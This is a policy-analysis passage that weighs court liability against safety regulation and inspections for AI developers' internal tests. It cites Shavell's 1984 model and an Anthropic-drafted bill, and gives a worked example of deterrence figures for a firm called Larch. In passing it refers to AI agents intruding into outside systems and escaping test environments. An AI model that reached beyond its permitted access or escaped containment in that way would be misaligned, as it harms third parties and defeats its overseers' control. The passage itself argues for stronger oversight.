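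A company that could not pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. OpenAI and Google could easily pay for the known intrusions, so lawsuits can deal with those. Regulation is better suited to a blackout or a failure of hospital systems across a region, where the harm could exceed what a company can pay.

The strongest argument for regulating internal tests is that victims may not sue. They often don't know that an agent entered their systems, and Hugging Face, which did know, chose not to sue. An inspector can find an open test environment before anything escapes from it.

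Enforcing liability through the courts costs money only when someone brings a case, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. Only a handful of developers run dangerous tests, so this difference doesn't favour liability as it would if thousands of small firms ran them. Taxpayers also need not bear the cost of supervision. Under a bill that Anthropic has drafted, developers could pay the outside evaluators, who would have to tell the Commerce Department of an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

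A legislature can use both liability and safety regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than either alone, because regulators make mistakes when they lack information, and liability deters too little when some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. With both in place, a developer that had followed every rule would still pay for harm that the rules failed to anticipate.

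Regulation would also make liability easier to apply. At Larch, where outsiders trace only 10 per cent of intrusions, a court would have to award $100 million for $10 million of harm to deter concealment. If a duty to monitor and regular inspections raised the share traced to 80 per cent, the necessary award would fall to $12.5 million. Larch would then save much less by hiding an intrusion, and a judge could award that sum without stretching the law on punitive damages.
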